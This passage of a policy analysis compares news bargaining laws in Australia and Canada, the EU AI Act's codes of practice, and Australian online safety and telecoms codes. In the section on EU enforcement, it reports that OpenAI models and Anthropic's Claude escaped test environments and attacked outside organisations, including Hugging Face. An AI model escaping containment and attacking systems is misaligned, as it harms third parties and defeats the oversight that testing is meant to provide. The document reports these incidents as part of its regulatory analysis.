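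The best offers are still A$10 million apart, the full width of the range in which the panel's figure could fall. If both sides knew that the figure would fall between A$9 million and A$11 million, their best offers would be those two amounts, and many parties would rather settle a gap of that size than pay for a hearing. The economist Henry Farber showed in 1980 that uncertainty about the arbitrator's view keeps final offers apart, so offers converge only as far as both sides can predict the panel's decision.

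The panel's decision would be hard to predict in a first case about news, which has no settled market price. The offers could also stay apart because the publisher expects a generous panel and the platform expects a strict one. A small publisher that cannot afford to lose might ask for A$12 million instead of A$15 million. This would narrow the gap but reduce the payment the publisher could expect on average.

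The example also assumes that the platform has to stay until the panel decides. No Australian panel has heard a case, so there is no local evidence of how the procedure would turn out.

### Facebook's news block and the amendments

In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia if the bill became law. By mid-February it was signing deals with large publishers, including Seven West Media, Nine and News Corp.

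From 18 February, Facebook blocked Australians from seeing or sharing news on its service and blocked everyone else from sharing Australian news. The block also removed pages run by health departments, charities and the national weather bureau. Facebook called those removals a mistake. In 2022 it denied whistleblowers' claims, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, that it had deliberately made the block too broad to gain leverage.

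On 23 February Frydenberg announced a compromise with Facebook, which agreed to restore news. The government amended the bill in four ways:

- Before designating a platform, the Treasurer must consider whether it has already contributed significantly to the news industry through commercial deals.
- The Treasurer must give a platform a month's notice before designating it.
- A platform may pay publishers different amounts without breaking the rule against discrimination.
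- The parties must try mediation before arbitration.

Parliament passed the code two days later. Liberal Party NSW's *Parliament Passes News Media and Digital Bargaining Code* (2021) presented it as a remedy for unequal bargaining power. But the first amendment let a platform avoid the code by signing enough deals to satisfy the Treasurer. Arbitration became a statutory backstop to private contracts, and the platform could choose which publishers to approach first.

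### Deals without a designation

No Treasurer has designated a platform, yet the two companies signed about 36 agreements with publishers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, opposition senator Henderson credited Google with about 70% of the deals. The contracts are confidential, but State of Digital Publishing published an estimate that they brought publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year.

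Google had resisted paying for years but signed its largest Australian contracts in the weeks around the vote. That timing makes it hard to explain the deals without the code, and a 2022 Treasury review concluded that at least some of them would not have happened otherwise.

The largest publishers did best. Google reportedly paid Seven and Nine about A$30 million a year each. The public broadcaster ABC used the money from its deals to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities, and Country Press Australia negotiated for its local newspapers as a group. But Facebook refused deals with SBS, the multicultural public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, although Google signed with both. Publishers that were turned down could not force a platform into arbitration unless the platform had been designated.

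### Canada tests the way out

The code applies only to platforms that make news available, so a platform can avoid it by dropping news. This happened in Canada, whose Online News Act of June 2023 followed the Australian model, including final-offer arbitration. Unlike the Australian code, the Act applied to platforms above certain thresholds without waiting for a minister to designate them.

Meta, formerly Facebook Inc., responded that summer by blocking news for Canadian users on Facebook and Instagram. It said that journalism contributed so little to its earnings that removing news was easier than complying, according to Swinburne University's *Canada's Online News Act may let Meta and Google decide the winners* (2023). The block is still in place.

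Google also threatened to remove Canadian news but reached an agreement in November 2023. It pays C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, to a single organisation that distributes the money to publishers and broadcasters, and in return it is exempt from bargaining under the Act. The exemption runs until 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (Law, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog. Officials had estimated that their draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million a year, so the threat may have saved it more than C$70 million a year.

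The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that engagement with Canadian outlets' posts on Facebook and Instagram, such as likes, comments and shares, fell by 85% in the first year of Meta's block. Their engagement across all social media fell by 43%, so other services did not make up for the loss. The group also found that almost 30% of local outlets stopped posting on social media, and that fewer than a quarter of Canadians knew Meta had blocked news.

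The researchers measured engagement rather than income, and they compared outlets before and after the block without a similar country as a control. Meta had already been showing people less news, but an 85% fall in engagement is too large to blame on a gradual change. The fall affected local outlets that had few other ways to reach readers.

Meta seems to have lost very little. Reuters reported in August 2023 that two analytics firms had found no real change in how many Canadians used Facebook or how long they spent on it, though the figures covered only the first weeks.

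### Meta's refusal and the value of news

On 1 March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, which were reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. That June, Nine cited the loss as one reason for cutting up to 200 jobs. The government could have designated Meta, but after Meta blocked news in Canada, it had to expect the same in Australia. Publishers would then have lost their Facebook readers without recovering the money. Meta told a parliamentary committee that it had not ruled out blocking news.

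The refusal revived the argument over what news is worth to a platform. Meta says news makes up less than 3% of what people see on Facebook. In a test lasting about two and a half months, Google removed European news publishers from its search results and other services for 1% of users in eight European countries. It reported in 2025 that usage had fallen by 0.8% and that any effect on advertising revenue was too small to distinguish from zero.

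Both companies had a financial interest in getting a low result. Google's test also left news from other sources in place and affected too few people to become a public controversy. A search engine that dropped news for everyone might lose users' trust in a way the experiment could not detect.

Researchers who favour payment reached much larger figures. In 2023 a team that included Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University estimated that Google and Meta owed American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year. Most of the difference comes from the method. Google estimated the revenue it would lose without news, while the American team estimated the value that platforms and publishers create together and assigned half to the publishers.

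The most a platform would willingly pay is the revenue it would lose without news, and Canada suggests that for Facebook this is close to nothing. Sharing the joint value equally has to be justified by fairness or by the public benefit of journalism, and a platform that can drop news has no reason to accept either argument. Any law that relied on bargaining alone would therefore struggle to make Meta pay.

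### The News Bargaining Incentive

The Australian government responded with a plan to charge platforms whether or not they carried news. It announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024 but paused work on it two months later, after President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that imposed levies on American companies (UTS's *When the levy breaks* (2025)). Ministers published a draft in April 2026 and changed its terms repeatedly before Parliament passed it on 20 August.

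| Term | April 2026 draft | 3 August changes | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue charged | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising | Australian digital advertising |
| News groups needed for an offset | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Offset for each A$1 paid to a small publisher | A$1.70 | A$2 | A$2 |
| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Excluded | Included | Included |

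The last increase in the rate came on the day of the vote. Some reports that day, including Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026), gave the earlier figure of 2.5%. In *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, Henderson claimed that the opposition Coalition, whose support the government had sought, had secured the increase.

The levy applies to corporate groups that have more than A$250 million in relevant Australian advertising revenue and run either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with more than 10 million. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn are expected to pay it.

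A platform reduces its levy by paying news businesses. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized group counts as A$2 and each dollar paid to a larger one as A$1.50. Payments to any one group can offset no more than a quarter of the levy, and a platform gets no offset unless it has made new payments to at least eight groups in the year.

If a platform earned A$2.4 billion from Australian advertising in one year, its levy two years later would be 2.75% of that, or A$66 million. A deal with any one publisher could cancel at most A$16.5 million of it.

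| Deals | Paid by the platform | Counts against the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Three large publishers, A$11 million each | A$33 million | A$49.5 million |
| Five small publishers, A$1.65 million each | A$8.25 million | A$16.5 million |
| Total | A$41.25 million | A$66 million |

The platform saves A$24.75 million by signing deals. It saves more after tax because the deals are deductible while the levy, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*, is not. If the platform paid Australian company tax at 30% on this income, the deals would cost it about A$29 million after tax, compared with A$66 million for the levy if it refused.

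A platform with only seven of the eight deals it needs would owe the whole levy on top of what it had paid those seven publishers. The eighth publisher could in theory demand a very high price, but the platform can approach another publisher instead, unless it has left the talks until the last days of its reporting year, when deals must be complete.

The levy raises the cost of refusing deals, but the offset limits what publishers can win. Once the platform has spent enough to cancel its bill, further spending benefits it only through credits it can carry into later years. If it signed no deals, all A$66 million would go to the news industry, A$24.75 million more than under the deals.

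Publishers cannot easily exploit this. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) explains that the government will distribute the levy mainly by how many journalists each business employs, with extra weight for small and regional outlets, and may use 10% for grants. Before weighting, a publisher with a fifth of the eligible journalists would get about A$11.9 million if the platform refused every deal, slightly more than the A$11 million in the example. But if the publisher held out and the platform signed with others, the fund would receive nothing from that platform, so most publishers will probably take the deal.

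*Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news* (Maguire, 2026) reports that the levy is expected to raise about A$300 million a year. If the platforms offset the whole levy through deals with publishers, publishers would receive between A$150 million and A$200 million, depending on how much went to small publishers. That is no more than the lowest estimate for the old code, even though TikTok and LinkedIn are now among the payers.

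### What the levy leaves out

Stand-alone AI services do not count as search services, so an assistant that answers questions mainly from a language model creates no liability for its owner. A search engine that uses a model to summarise its results is still covered. Google therefore owes the levy on advertising in its search engine even when an AI summary appears above the links, but a chatbot giving the same summary could fall outside the law.

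The exclusion matters more as readers move from search engines to assistants. The companies that run those assistants have bought licences from some publishers, but the levy gives them no reason to sign with the rest. A platform can also shift advertising from a covered service to an excluded one, subject to rules against schemes to avoid the charge.

### Who gets the money

Critics accused the largest publishers of shaping both the 2021 code and the levy. The strongest evidence comes from the final weeks of drafting the levy. In early August the government cut the maximum share of a platform's levy that a deal with one publisher could cancel from 25% to 17%. Nine and News Corp argued that this undervalued the companies employing the most journalists, and ministers restored the higher figure within days, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*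 (2026). In the example above, the lower cap would have reduced the largest deal with a large publisher that could count fully towards cancelling the levy from A$11 million to about A$7.5 million.

In return, ministers offered smaller publishers an increase in the number of required deals from six to eight. Country Press Australia's president, Damian Morgan, welcomed the change. It protects small publishers less than it appears to, because four deals at the cap would cancel the whole levy and the other four could apparently be tiny.

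UTS described how the companion fund would distribute any levy the platforms paid. Its researchers had earlier objected that a large publisher could sign a deal and also claim from the fund. They argued that the scheme would need to raise a reasonable amount from the levy to help smaller outlets. The law's two aims therefore conflict, because each deal shrinks the fund that pays publishers the platforms did not approach.

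News Corp had the opposite complaint about the August changes. Its Australian chairman, Michael Miller, said they "gut the incentive" to strike deals (AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026)). The assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, replied in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that the government had narrowed the charge to advertising to target the part of the business that uses news, and had raised the rate to keep the total about the same. Miller spoke before the final increase, which makes refusing a deal more expensive than either earlier rate would have on the same advertising revenue.

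### From link tax to plain tax

The first objection to the 2021 code was that it taxed links. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, told the Senate that charging for links would undermine a basic principle of the web, that anyone may link to anything. Lump-sum payments partly answered this, because a platform would not pay for each link, but removing links to news was still the only way to avoid the code.

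The levy removes that reason to block news, since a platform owes the same amount whether or not it carries news. It also weakens the claim that platforms are paying for something they use. Meta (2026) calls the levy a retroactive tax on a few foreign companies with no credible connection to journalism. The law does apply retroactively, to the financial year that ended in June 2026, before Parliament voted. Transitional rules let a wider range of existing deals count towards the offset.

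Meta also argues that publishers post their work voluntarily and keep all the advertising revenue from the resulting visits (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). Canada's figures support both the point that Facebook's audience is valuable to publishers and the ACCC's reply that publishers could hardly refuse to be on Facebook, which is why a price agreed between the two sides is a poor guide to what the news is worth.

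Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, accepts that journalism needs public support but objects to making profitable companies negotiate with unprofitable ones. He suggests using corporate tax revenue from platforms to support public-interest journalism, with stricter standards for what qualifies. The levy partly follows this proposal, since a platform that signs no deals with publishers pays it as an ordinary tax. The government kept the negotiations because it preferred commercial deals, which also let publishers earn money without applying to a government department.

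### American trade pressure

Three of the four companies expected to pay are American, and the US government has treated the levy as a trade dispute. *Australia waits on retaliation from the US over the News Bargaining Incentive* (Gray, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a White House spokesperson grouped taxes of this kind with "other forms of foreign extortion". After the vote, NetChoice, a technology lobby group, asked for an investigation under Section 301, the US law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices.

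CCIA, another technology trade association, makes the most detailed legal argument in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026). The free trade agreement between Australia and the United States prohibits making an advantage conditional on buying domestic content. CCIA argues that the offset does this, because a platform pays less tax only if it spends on Australian news. It also objects that American firms bear most of the burden.

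Mulino replied that the levy applies regardless of a platform's country of origin and "would stack up" against an investigation, according to *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe* (Maguire, 2026). The first claim is plausible because TikTok's parent company is Chinese, but it does not answer the argument about domestic content, which would apply even if every payer were Australian.

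The Public Interest Journalism Initiative, an Australian research and advocacy group, reported in September that experts thought retaliation was almost certain but that Australia could withstand it (*If the US takes a swing over the NBI, should Australia take the hit?* (2026)). The platforms' first returns, for 2025–26, are due by the end of December, and there are no figures yet on whether they will sign deals or pay.

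### Canada reconsiders

Canada has been more willing to give way. It dropped a separate tax on digital services in June 2025 to keep trade talks with the United States going. In November 2026 *Politico* reported, citing one anonymous official, that Canada was close to a deal with Meta over the Online News Act.

Under the rumoured deal Law describes, Meta would restore news from mainstream outlets and receive an exemption without paying anything under the Act. It would then seek to license selected Canadian publishers' work for its AI products. Rachel Curran, a Meta executive, has linked the proposal to the trade talks. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, was confident that the report was only a rumour.

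Law objects that Meta would regain its readers for nothing and choose which publishers to pay, as it did before the Act. That describes the terms fairly but leaves out the block's harm to local outlets that have stopped posting. Some publishers would gain more from getting their old audience back than from a law under which Meta has never paid them.

The culture minister, Marc Miller, has conceded that the Online News Act has not worked as quickly as the government hoped. A parliamentary committee nevertheless recommended upholding it in the trade talks and considering an update to cover AI. Google's agreement expires in 2029, and Law expects the company to argue by then that AI answers have replaced the search links it agreed to pay for.

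## Codes written under a statute: Europe's AI code and Australia's registered codes

Australia's news levy applies whether or not platforms and publishers make deals. A legislature can similarly decide, before talks on a code of conduct begin, what will happen if they fail. When the British working group on copyright and AI gave up in 2024, nobody else had the job of finishing its text, and AI developers carried on as before. Under the EU's AI Act and several Australian statutes, a public body can finish an unfinished code or write its own.

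Under this kind of statutory backstop, a firm that refuses to agree can no longer count on keeping its present practice, so it gains less by stalling. Objectors also lose their veto, because the text can go ahead without them. This is true of the people a code is meant to protect as well as the firms that must follow it.

### Article 56 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 53 requires them to document their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats to safety, fundamental rights or society.

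Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet the duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the finished code inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself through a procedure that involves the member states.

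The Commission "may" set such rules, so it could have chosen not to. But the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would apply from 2 August 2025 regardless, and a developer that blocked the code would have had less guidance on what they meant. The British developers of 2023 faced no comparable duty.

Article 56 also gave the two sides unequal roles. The AI Office could invite model providers to help draft the code and adhere to it. Civil society, academics and other industries, including rights holders, "may support the process", but their signatures were not required.

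The original article also let the Commission give an approved code "general validity", which would extend it to firms that had not signed. Legislators deleted this power in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new wording, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission still assesses the code and publishes its verdict, but it can no longer impose the code on a developer that refuses to sign.

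### How the text changed

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. More than 1,000 stakeholders commented, and the chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, followed the copyright chapter through every draft. Its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to stakeholders who pushed back against the text.

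| Subject | First two drafts | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs from data mining | Preference for robots.txt | Firm commitment to robots.txt, weaker efforts on other signals | Firm commitment to robots.txt and to other signals that meet set conditions |
| Datasets obtained from others | Efforts to get assurances from the supplier | Weaker checks | No commitment |
| Infringing output | First, controls on the finished AI system; then limits on similar output from the model | Limits on memorisation | Safeguards against output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner" |
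| Information on copyright compliance | Public disclosure | Disclosure encouraged but not required | Disclosure encouraged but not required |

Some of the changes favoured rights holders. The chair of the copyright group had insisted that developers could commit firmly only to robots.txt, because it was the only international standard available. Rights holders and COMMUNIA replied that robots.txt does not suit work that reaches the public through someone else's platform. A songwriter, for example, cannot edit a streaming service's robots.txt file. The final text also covers other machine-readable signals if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

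Those conditions limit what rights holders won. The IETF's AI Preferences group has not yet produced a standard for developers to follow, and EU-level talks would give developers another chance to object.

The clause on output went through the most versions. Developers and civil society groups both attacked the original plan for controls on finished systems, which COMMUNIA thought would require filters that endangered users' rights. The drafters later dropped "memorisation" because it is a technical term with no legal definition. The final wording refers instead to infringement, which courts define. It therefore commits developers to prevent something that copyright law may already forbid, and does not specify when a model's output infringes.

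The drafters could avoid disputed law in this way because the EU had already settled whether developers needed permission, the question that stopped the British talks. Under the EU's opt-out rule, the code had to explain only how to respect a rights holder's objection. Rights holders still dispute how far that rule covers AI training.

The first two drafts of the safety chapter included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of a powerful model had to assess. The third draft required providers to assess only four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It moved threats to fundamental rights to a list that providers could choose to consider. Some of the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this contradicted the law and could allow serious harm to elections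 and the economy, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*.

The final chapter has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the third draft, partly because the drafters merged some. It keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires providers to follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. The legislators recovered some of what they had lost, although each provider still judges for itself whether a risk outside the four is serious enough to assess.

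The code still needed interpretation after it was published. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It analysed the wording with the methods lawyers use for statutes and added a checklist for companies. So the drafters did not settle the code's meaning either, and companies that signed in 2025 are learning what they agreed to from the Commission, which can fine them.

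### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, which still included those six, as well as Anthropic, but no Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation, created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

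The trade association CCIA, whose members include several signatories, said the final code imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign shows that companies had a choice, though the Commission had made signing more comfortable than refusing.

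### What the rights holders rejected

Rights holders objected to every version they saw. In a letter about the second draft, published by magazinemedia.eu, they complained that developers would need to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to the works they used. The EU's copyright directive makes lawful access a condition of the data mining exception. The rights holders also feared that a developer could escape blame for pirated material by relying on a worthless assurance from whoever compiled the dataset.

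In March 2025 a coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the third draft. Their *Joint statement on the third draft*, published by the academic publishers' association STM, concluded that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." The coalition objected that developers would have to exclude only some piracy sites, and that creators could file complaints with no guarantee that developers would resolve them.

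The statement makes sense as a bargaining position because, under Article 56, the Commission could have written common rules if the draft had failed, and Article 53 would have applied in any case. British rights holders in 2024, by contrast, could expect only a continued dispute. But the European coalition was betting that the Commission would write stricter rules than the experts it had appointed, and the Commission gave little sign that it would. Asked about the criticisms that week, it said that the code was a compromise and that it would judge the final draft before deciding whether to approve it.

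Rights holders still objected to the final code. On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations representing journalists, translators, actors, film producers and record companies signed the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's global association. They called the code, its guidelines and the template for summarising training data "a missed opportunity" and accused the Commission of largely ignoring the people Article 53 was meant to help. By 1 August the Commission had confirmed the code as adequate.

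The rights holders' most convincing objection is to the loss of public disclosure, because they cannot enforce an opt-out without knowing how a developer handles it. COMMUNIA, which often disagrees with rights holders about copyright, made the same criticism and also called the result a missed opportunity. The fear that developers would escape liability is less well founded. The code concerns compliance with the AI Act, so an owner can still sue a signatory for infringement. GEMA won its case against OpenAI over song lyrics four months after OpenAI signed the code.

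By COMMUNIA's account, the drafters reconsidered the checks on third-party datasets because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. But rights holders had objected that the checks were too weak, and deleting them did not address that. IAPP reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the whole code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. Rights holders complained that the code suited the developers.

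### What a signature is worth

Signatories can use the code to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Non-signatories must report their own measures and are expected to explain how these satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

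The benefit is limited because only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models by October 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). A signatory can withdraw at any time, and each company decides again whether to sign when the AI Office updates the code.

This limits what the drafters can ask for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could meet the Act's copyright duties in its own way at a cost of 8, plus 5 for explaining its approach and answering extra questions. It will sign the copyright chapter if following it costs less than 13. If the drafters add a commitment that raises that cost from 12 to 14, the developer will decline to sign the chapter, as xAI did, and do only what it thinks the Act requires.

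The code can therefore be only slightly stricter than a developer's own reading of the law. The Commission could make room for a stricter code by questioning non-signatories more closely, or by interpreting the Act itself more strictly, which would make refusing to sign less attractive.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to demand information, test models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. It expected them to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, described the supervision before August as very cooperative.

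The first serious test involved two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

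In October the Commission asked both companies for details. It has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

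Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the research exemption applies, a code on managing risk would have no legal force at the stage when the incidents happened.

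Signing has not protected either company from scrutiny. It also has not shown that they kept their commitments, because the Commission relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. Several civil society groups made this point in an open letter to EU leaders that autumn and asked them to fund independent checks on providers' claims, such as those about their computing power use and their models' evaluation results.

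The enforcement reported so far has concerned safety. Copyright enforcement may follow, because the August requests covered all three chapters and the AI Office has opened a channel for complaints. Until then, rights holders have little evidence to change their low opinion of the code.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and to tell people when they are seeing a deepfake. The Commission published a second code on these duties on 10 June 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign it agree to combine several marking methods, including digitally signed metadata stored in the file that records its origin.

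CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. They included Meta, which had refused the first code, and Getty Images, despite its lawsuit against Stability AI. The statutory arrangement was much the same as for the first code. Independent experts wrote the text, signatories can expect enforcement to focus on the code, and under the amended Act the Commission can set common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

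The number of signatures exaggerates the difference between the codes. Few companies develop general-purpose models, but any business that publishes AI-generated images can sign the other code's section for users of the technology, as the airline Lufthansa and the jeweller Bulgari did. Meta's decisions are a better comparison because it provides models covered by both codes, and it accepted one and refused the other.

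The codes differ mainly in what they would cost developers. Marking an image does not require a developer to pay anyone, and it does not imply that the developer broke the law when it trained the model. Some companies were already marking images; OpenAI, for example, used signed metadata and watermarks. A copyright commitment can help owners find out who used their work and demand money for it, so each clause moves value from one industry to the other. Marking moves very little value between them, and publishers and AI developers both lose if readers cannot tell a real photograph from a fake one.

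The drafters also made compliance easier for the media. News organisations may use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for an exception to the labelling rule, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It is too early to say whether signatories mark their content reliably. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking.

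### Australia's online safety codes

Australian law gives the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, a more direct role. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight parts of the online industry, from social media to equipment makers. The commissioner registers a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If a code does not, the commissioner can write a binding industry standard. A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help draft it.

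The first codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. On 1 June 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accepted five of the eight. She postponed a decision on the search engine code because Microsoft and Google had begun adding generative AI to their search engines after it was drafted. She registered a revised version that September.

She refused the other two, one covering private messaging, email, games and dating services, and the other covering websites, apps and online file storage. Neither draft firmly committed services such as email providers and cloud storage to detect child abuse images that authorities had already identified.

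The commissioner then wrote standards for both groups. Technology companies and privacy campaigners objected that her November 2023 drafts could force providers to scan encrypted messages. The final standards made clear that providers would not have to weaken their encryption. The industry lost control of the text but could still influence it, much as European rights holders could comment on a code they did not write.

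The five accepted codes took effect on 16 December 2023, and the standards that followed the refusal took effect about a year later, on 22 December 2024. A company that dislikes a proposed rule could gain that year by submitting a weak draft.

The second round of codes covered children's access to pornography and other harmful material. The commissioner asked the industry to strengthen its drafts, including on AI companion chatbots, and registered all nine codes in June and September 2025. The last six took effect in March 2026. The industry now knew that she would reject a draft she considered weak, which probably made it more willing to concede. But these codes also required less of encrypted services, which had been the hardest issue in 2023.

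Binding rules also reach firms that would never join a working group. In September 2025 the regulator formally warned a British company whose services made fake nude images of real people, including Australian schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users that November.

The two refusals support the statutory review's advice that the regulator should draft the codes, because it ended up writing the most difficult rules anyway. The codes it registered without dispute support leaving the drafting to industry, at least for services whose operators have little reason to resist.

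### Australia's telecoms consumer code

The Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code covers advertising, contracts, billing and debt. The phone and internet companies' trade body drafts it, and ACMA decides whether to register it. The trade body must consult a consumer organisation but does not need its agreement.

The code worked best after a clear threat. In September 2011 ACMA finished an inquiry into the industry's poor customer service and said it would impose a standard unless the industry wrote a much stronger code. The new code, which ACMA registered in July 2012, required companies to give customers a short summary of each plan and warn them as they approached their limits. Complaints to the industry's ombudsman fell from about 198,000 in 2010–11 to about 124,000 in 2014–15. They rose again to about 168,000 in 2017–18, as households moved to the national broadband network, so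 other changes in the industry affect the figure too.

Ministers have since directed ACMA to write standards on the most sensitive subjects instead of leaving them to the industry, usually because the code protected vulnerable people too weakly. These standards cover complaints handling (from 2018), customers in financial hardship (2024) and customers affected by domestic violence (2025). A standard was also easier to enforce than a code, because ACMA could seek a penalty under a code only if a company disobeyed an order to comply with it. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to let ACMA act on a code breach directly and to raise the maximum penalty from A$250,000 to about A$10 million.

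The industry began another rewrite of the code in 2023. ACCAN, the main consumer organisation, argued that rules on matters such as selling and credit checks belonged in standards written by the regulator. Like the European rights holders, it rejected a text that did not need its consent. But its objections had more effect, because Australian ministers had already shown they would replace parts of the code one subject at a time.

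### Whether a rejected code can succeed

The EU's AI code has not collapsed. Most of the leading Western developers have signed it, and it gives the AI Office something specific to ask them about. It achieved this without the consent of rights holders, which the British working group would have needed to produce a meaningful code.

But it is doubtful that the copyright chapter is a negotiated code. Rights holders commented on the text, but experts wrote it, the Commission approved it and developers signed it. An agreement between two industries normally settles something between them, but the chapter left rights holders free to sue, and they have continued to do so.

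European rights holders are probably still better off than British ones. The developers that signed the chapter have promised to obey robots.txt and to accept complaints, and since August 2026 a regulator has been able to enforce those promises. Most of this advantage comes from the Act, which also binds Meta. The code adds detail, which rights holders think is worse for them than what the Commission or a court would have decided. Whether they are right will be hard to judge until the AI Office brings a copyright case.

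The safety chapter's critics were legislators and civil society groups, not a rival industry with its own lawyers and lawsuits, and the people exposed to the risks had no delegation of their own. They cannot fall back on a copyright lawsuit when they object, so they depend much more on the regulator.

The Australian cases suggest that a practical test is whether an objection can change what the regulator does. Inman Grant refused two codes that the industry supported, and ministers replaced parts of the telecoms code after consumer groups criticised it. The European Commission approved the AI code two days after 40 organisations rejected it, although it could have found the code inadequate. The Commission may have been right that the alternative was worse, since the duties were about to start and no other text was ready, but the missed deadline of 2 May had left it almost no time to choose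 anything else.

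## Agreements that were reached: what each side gave

The European Commission could approve an AI code without the consent of rights holders, so they could not stop it. In three other negotiations, both sides accepted the result. American music publishers and streaming services agreed on a licence, which Congress enacted in 2018, and British rights holders and search engines signed a code on pirate websites in 2017. Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on AI from the studios in 2023 and renewed them in 2026.

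### The Music Modernization Act

Streaming services such as Spotify licensed recordings in bulk from record companies. Compositions have separate copyrights, and for these the services relied on a compulsory licence dating from 1909, which required a separate notice to the owner of each song. With tens of millions of songs on offer, they often did not know who owned a song.

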